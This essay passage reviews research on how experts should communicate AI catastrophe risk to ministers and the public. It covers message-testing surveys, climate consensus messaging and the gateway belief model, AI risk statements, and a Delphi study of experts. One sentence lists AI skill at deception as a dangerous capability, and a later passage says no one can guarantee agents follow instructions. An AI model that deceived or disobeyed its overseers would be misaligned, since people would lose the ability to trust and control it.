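People who want experts to lead with the most likely outcome worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, that had people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns at once, but it doesn't show that ministers have the time, or newspapers the space, to address both.

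Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, raise a different objection to extinction warnings, that they don't mobilise people. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose after news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to AI.

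A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if they all work. The survey had no control group, and it didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed a petition. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower its theme's average. Different sentences about extinction might have done better.

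The researcher's aim also differs from that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation. She wants the minister to understand a risk. If she fears extinction but talks about jobs because they are more persuasive, she risks the suspicion that Nate Soares described among politicians who heard dire warnings followed by modest requests. If she is equally worried about jobs, she can mention both.

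Soares's own Harvard talk in March 2026 tested the blunt approach. The audience's mean estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the effect because participants chose between broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only by a whole band. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject.

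Kestin and Soares had no control group that heard a different talk, and they served as the moderator and the speaker themselves. Only about half of the audience answered both surveys. The clearest sign of self-selection is that 93% of the participants already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

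The 70% figure shows that many Americans were willing to call AI risk a priority before most of these experiments took place. But people can agree with a statement like that without weighing AI against other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, 60% about its effect on relationships, and only 31% were confident it would benefit humanity.

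Other polls at the time found that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, though most also considered a catastrophe unlikely. These answers are consistent, since it is reasonable to worry about an unlikely disaster. They suggest that much of the public already has roughly the level of concern that the median AI researcher's 5% estimate would justify. A message that only raises concern may therefore achieve less than one that helps people decide how much is worth spending to prevent a catastrophe.

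### An experiment that would test the four positions

None of these experiments compared people's responses to a central estimate and a worst case for the same AI risk, and none tested ministers or their advisers. Juanchich and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether their findings apply to policymakers.

A better experiment would start with one imaginary expert who puts the chance of a particular catastrophe at 5%. The experimenters would randomly assign participants to five groups. Every message the participants received would be consistent with the expert's estimate.

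| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | "Humans will most likely keep control of AI this century." |
| Worst plausible outcome | "Humans could permanently lose control of AI this century, and most people could die." |
| Whole range | "Humans will most likely keep control of AI this century. I put the chance that they permanently lose it and most people die at 5%. Other experts' estimates run from below 1% to above 90%." |
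| Own belief | "I think there is a 5% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI this century and most people die." |
| No message | A text on another subject |

The experimenters would first ask the four groups that read a message what probability they think the expert has in mind. The right answer is 5%, so this would directly test whether people mistake an unlabelled worst case for a prediction. If the worst-case group's median answer is 40%, the advocates of central estimates are right that people do. If the median is close to zero in the first group, which reads the central estimate, then central estimates lead people to underestimate the expert's probability.

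Next, participants would decide whether the government should buy the safety programme from the earlier example, which would halve the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 5% probability, the programme is worth $2.5 trillion. Someone who relies on the expert and cares only about expected cost should accept a price of $10 billion and refuse a price of $10 trillion. A message has reassured people too much if it leads them to refuse both prices, and alarmed them too much if it leads them to accept both. Most opinion surveys can't make this distinction, because they score more concern as better or worse without a benchmark for how much concern the evidence justifies.

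The experimenters should also measure trust in the expert and concern about present harms, and contact the participants again a few months later. They could then tell half of them that the expert had warned of a smaller AI accident that never happened, and ask everyone how they would respond to a new warning. Some answers should require participants to give something up, such as part of their payment in exchange for a longer briefing.

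Two more groups could show whether it matters how the disagreement is presented. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing* describes a useful design for this. People read forecasts of sea-level rise from two experts, who either disagreed, with one predicting 10 inches and the other 40, or agreed on a range of 10 to 40 inches. An AI version could have one expert say 1% and another 20%, or have both say "between 1% and 20%".

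The experimenters would need about 930 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the effect that a numerical range has on trust in a figure. The five main groups would need roughly 4,700 people in total, which is feasible with the public but not with ministers. With 500 officials, or 100 in each group, the experimenters could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. They could detect an effect as large as that of vague words on trust in a figure, but could easily miss a smaller one.

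## Whether a consensus message works and whether AI could have one

A minister who can't weigh the evidence herself may ask what most experts think. For over a decade, climate campaigners have answered that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They hope that people who learn this will come to share the scientists' view and then support action. Psychologists call this consensus messaging and have tested it in more than two dozen countries. Before AI experts copy it, they need to know whether it works and whether they agree on anything comparable.

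### Where the 97% comes from

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, collected 11,944 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". A volunteer "citizen science team" (dana1981 and Cook, 2013, *Skeptical Science Study Finds 97% Consensus on Human-Caused Global Warming*) sorted the abstracts by what each stated or implied about the cause of warming.

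| Position on whether humans are causing global warming | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| No position | 66.4% |
| Endorsed | 32.6% |
| Rejected | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

Of the roughly 4,000 abstracts that took a position, about 3,900, or 97%, endorsed the consensus. When the team asked scientists to rate their own papers, the figure was 97.2%.

Critics objected that two-thirds of the abstracts stated no position. A paper on coral reefs need not discuss what causes warming, so the omission doesn't indicate doubt, but raters still have to decide how to count it. In an earlier study from 2004, Naomi Oreskes counted 75% of papers as agreeing because she assumed that papers on the effects of warming or on cutting emissions implicitly accepted the human cause. Cook's team rated 894 papers from her sample by its own rules and got 28%. Neither count found any paper in that sample that rejected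 the consensus, so the dispute was about how many papers to count as agreeing.

The 97% figure covers the claim that humans are causing warming, but not how fast it will happen, how much harm it will do or what governments should do about it. Skeptical Science, the website behind the study, explains that the team broadened its definition beyond papers that say how much of the warming humans cause. People often overstate the figure when they repeat it. *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) points out that President Obama added the word "dangerous" when he tweeted it. In the year the study appeared, IPCC scientists disagreed so much about climate sensitivity that they gave no best estimate for it.

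### The gateway belief model

The main theory of why a consensus message should work is the gateway belief model. It has four steps:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. She becomes more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it.
3. She worries about it more, partly because of these beliefs.
4. She becomes more supportive of public action.

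Perceived agreement is called the "gateway" because the message is supposed to affect everything else through it. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Most saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, while a control group read about something else. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

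The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points more than in the control group. For each point by which someone's estimate rose, belief that climate change is happening rose by about 0.12 points, and belief that humans are causing it by 0.15. By the model's own figures, the 12.8 points therefore add about 1.5 points to the first belief, 1.9 to the second and 1.3 to worry. Support for action depends on all three, so it should rise by

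0.08 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 1.9 + 0.19 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5 points out of 100.

The experiment could confirm every link in the chain and still imply that a single message barely changes what people want done.

### Kahan's objection and the larger tests

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how political identity shapes beliefs about science, doubted that the experiment confirmed the links. He reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* in 2017. The published averages for belief, worry and support had combined people who saw the message with people who didn't. When Kahan separated the groups, their answers after the message differed by only 1.3 to 2.6 points on each measure, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Among those who saw the message, 27% chose the highest possible score for support for action, compared with 29% of the control group, who had read items such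 as news about a *Star Wars* cartoon. Kahan concluded that the later links in the model were only correlations.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test than comparing final answers. On that test, the message did increase worry and belief in a human cause. Its effects on belief that climate change is happening and on support for action still fell short of significance, which they blamed on a control group of only 115 people. They also argued that a message can have an indirect effect too small to show up in a direct comparison.

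Two larger studies have since tested this. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) had 10,527 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
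|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Every effect in the American replication was statistically significant, which answers Kahan's main objection. But the effect on support was small. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 0.11 points among people who saw the message and by 0.03 points in the control group. In the 27-country test, the evidence slightly favored no effect on support. That test didn't measure beliefs both before and after the message, so it couldn't check the causal chain.

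Even the large effect at the top of the table may be overstated. Kahan noted that the 2015 experiment told people "97%" and then asked them for the percentage, and that nearly a third answered exactly 97. Some may have been repeating the number without believing it.

The effect was probably smaller in the 27-country test partly because its participants already put the agreement at about 85% on average, compared with 67% in the American sample. The researchers recruited on social media, and most participants had degrees. People who trusted climate scientists less and people on the political right changed their estimates more, apparently because their estimates started lower. This is good news for campaigners who feared that the message would backfire on sceptics. An earlier experiment had found this among Americans who strongly favoured free markets, but a larger one failed to reproduce it.

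The 27-country test also included a stronger message, which added that 88% of IPCC authors surveyed consider climate change a crisis. This message worked no better than the 97% figure alone. Participants had already guessed 84%, so they had little to learn from it, and some may have noticed that 12% didn't agree.

Opponents can also lower perceived agreement. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which Americans read misinformation about climate change. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement fell, and their support for action fell through the same chain. The effect of a message may also fade. Kahan cites an experiment in which people became more convinced that humans were causing climate change, but no more supportive of policies to limit it. Six months later, the change in belief had disappeared.

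### Whether agreement moves governments

Pearce and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that repeating a minimal fact distracts people from the real arguments, which are about values and policies. They point out that negotiators expected little from the 1987 talks on CFCs, even though scientists were said to agree about long-term ozone loss. In their account, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and a change of position by the big chemical companies did more than this agreement to produce a treaty. Texas became the leading American producer of wind power under Governor Rick Perry, who didn't accept the scientific consensus on climate change.

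According to their opponents, John Cook and Oreskes answered that "no consensus" remains a favourite argument of people who oppose climate policy, and that the fossil fuel industry's own market research had found raising doubt to be an effective tactic. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz similarly urged his clients to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate.

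In *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) thought it odd for scholars to rely on corporate research. They cited 2017 surveys in which only 13% of Americans knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agree. Yet 70% thought global warming was happening, and 69% of voters wanted to stay in the Paris climate agreement. People can therefore support a policy without knowing how far scientists agree, though knowing might still increase their support. Pearce and colleagues accept that the consensus is sometimes worth stating.

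People who have worked on climate campaigns have a more practical complaint. In the essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, someone who has spent most of a career on climate regrets the years spent on messages like the 97%, which had no connection to people's daily lives. The essay warns AI campaigners against the same mistake, citing an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people named job losses as a concern and only 27% named rogue AI. But it also credits climate scientists with building a consensus that "reassured policymakers". That matters more here because the researcher is talking to a minister, who can use expert agreement to defend a decision in parliament, while a member of the public has few ways to act on it. None of these experiments tested ministers, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

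### What the signatories of 2023 and 2025 agreed to

AI's nearest equivalent to the 97% figure is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was effectively a consensus message, since one of its stated aims was to let people know how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

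The signatories agreed only that the risk exists, that people can reduce it, and that doing so deserves a high priority. They didn't give a probability or a date, say how extinction might happen, or propose a policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could therefore honestly sign alongside someone who puts it at 90%, and the head of an AI company could sign alongside someone who wants to close that company.

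António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, exaggerated the statement when he said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". The statement compares priorities, not the sizes of the risks. Obama had exaggerated the 97% figure in much the same way. Fisher and Severini complain that Guterres also presented the statement as the uniform view of experts, when experts were deeply divided over whether human-level AI would threaten people or benefit them. They were also divided over whether AI will transform society at all, a question that gets less attention. This criticism of Guterres is fair, but it is less fair to the signatories, who never claimed to speak for the whole field.

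In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement with much more content. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of members of the public also signed.

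These people agreed on a policy without having to agree on a danger. The statement's introduction listed worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, and a signatory might have cared about only one. But naming a policy lost some support. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed in 2023, had not signed the new statement when it appeared. Support among climate scientists also drops, though by less, from 97% for the claim that humans are causing warming to 88% for the claim that it's a crisis.

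Neither statement can show what percentage of researchers agree with it, because a petition records only the people who sign. Cook's team could calculate a percentage because it counted the papers that rejected the consensus as well as those that endorsed it. Yann LeCun didn't sign in 2023, and neither did thousands of other researchers, who may have disagreed, had no opinion or never seen the statement.

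### Where 272 experts agreed and where they did not

A Delphi study is a better way to find out what a group agrees on, because it also records dissent. Experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts assessed the five-year outlook for 24 risks, from discrimination to misaligned AI.

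The experts agreed most about who is vulnerable and who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. For most of the risks, the experts agreed by this strict test that developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings for responsibility. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

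The experts didn't agree on which risks matter most. When each picked three top concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk, so the top choice was only about twice as common as chance would predict. The five risks rated most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank.

They disagreed even more about the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to about 12%.

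The study's headline finding is that experts judged 18 of the 24 risks to have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A minister could easily mistake this for a consensus, but the figures average the views of experts who disagree. The study also defines catastrophe much more broadly than most estimates of p(doom) do. A million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, so those who assessed each risk may have been the most worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

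### Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS

The 2025 statement would keep superintelligence banned until there is a broad scientific consensus, but it doesn't specify who would decide that one exists. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, distinguishes forming a consensus about what evidence means from producing or summarising it. Thousands of papers produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he found no established process for forming a consensus. He thinks the international AI summits are too political to do it. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity, and at the 2025 summit her successor, J.D. Vance, said he hadn't come to talk about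 AI safety.

Bommasani would borrow several practices from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who reach agreement by repeated discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they say so in calibrated language and describe the competing interpretations. Outsiders review the drafts. These rules should prevent a false consensus, but a panel could still trim its members' more extreme views to get a text that everyone accepts.

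One objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can handle this. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a company's employees have an interest in almost every AI policy question. The conference's expertise is also in building AI, so its members can say whether a safety test works, but not how much risk a country should accept. The UN panel, which didn't exist when Bommasani wrote the proposal, now does part of the job and has less reason to please the industry.

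### What an honest message could claim

"Experts agree about AI" could mean four things, and the evidence for them differs.

| What experts might agree on | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The probability of catastrophe | No agreement, even on its rough size. |
| Which risks matter most | Little agreement. No risk was a top-three concern for more than 27% of the Delphi experts. |
| What nobody knows how to do | Agreement among all 40 members of the UN panel that science can't guarantee AI agents will follow their instructions. |
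| What to do about it | Agreement among the Delphi experts that developers bear much of the responsibility. Many eminent experts want extinction risk to be a priority, and fewer have called for a ban. |

The third row is the best basis for a message because people with very different estimates can accept it. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely can still admit that no guarantee exists. It is also harder to attack than the 97% claim, which an opponent of climate policy can weaken by finding a scientist who dissents. Experts can disagree about how dangerous AI is without casting doubt on the absence of a guarantee.

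The weakness of such a message is that it claims too little to tell a minister whether to worry. The researcher could tell her both what experts agree on and where they part:

All 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI agree that nobody can yet guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. But experts' estimates of the probability of this leading to a catastrophe range from below 1% to above 90%.

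The climate experiments give little reason to expect a consensus message about AI risk to change many people's minds about policy. Such a message mostly corrects people who underestimate how much experts agree, and most American voters already agreed with the extinction statement in 2023. It might have more effect on a minister who assumes that the engineers have the problem under control.

Forty panel members are also a small group to represent a whole field. Without settling any policy, NeurIPS could ask everyone who registers whether they accept the exact sentence about guarantees, and publish how many said yes, no or "don't know". AI experts would then have a percentage with a known denominator, and the public could see which claim it covers.
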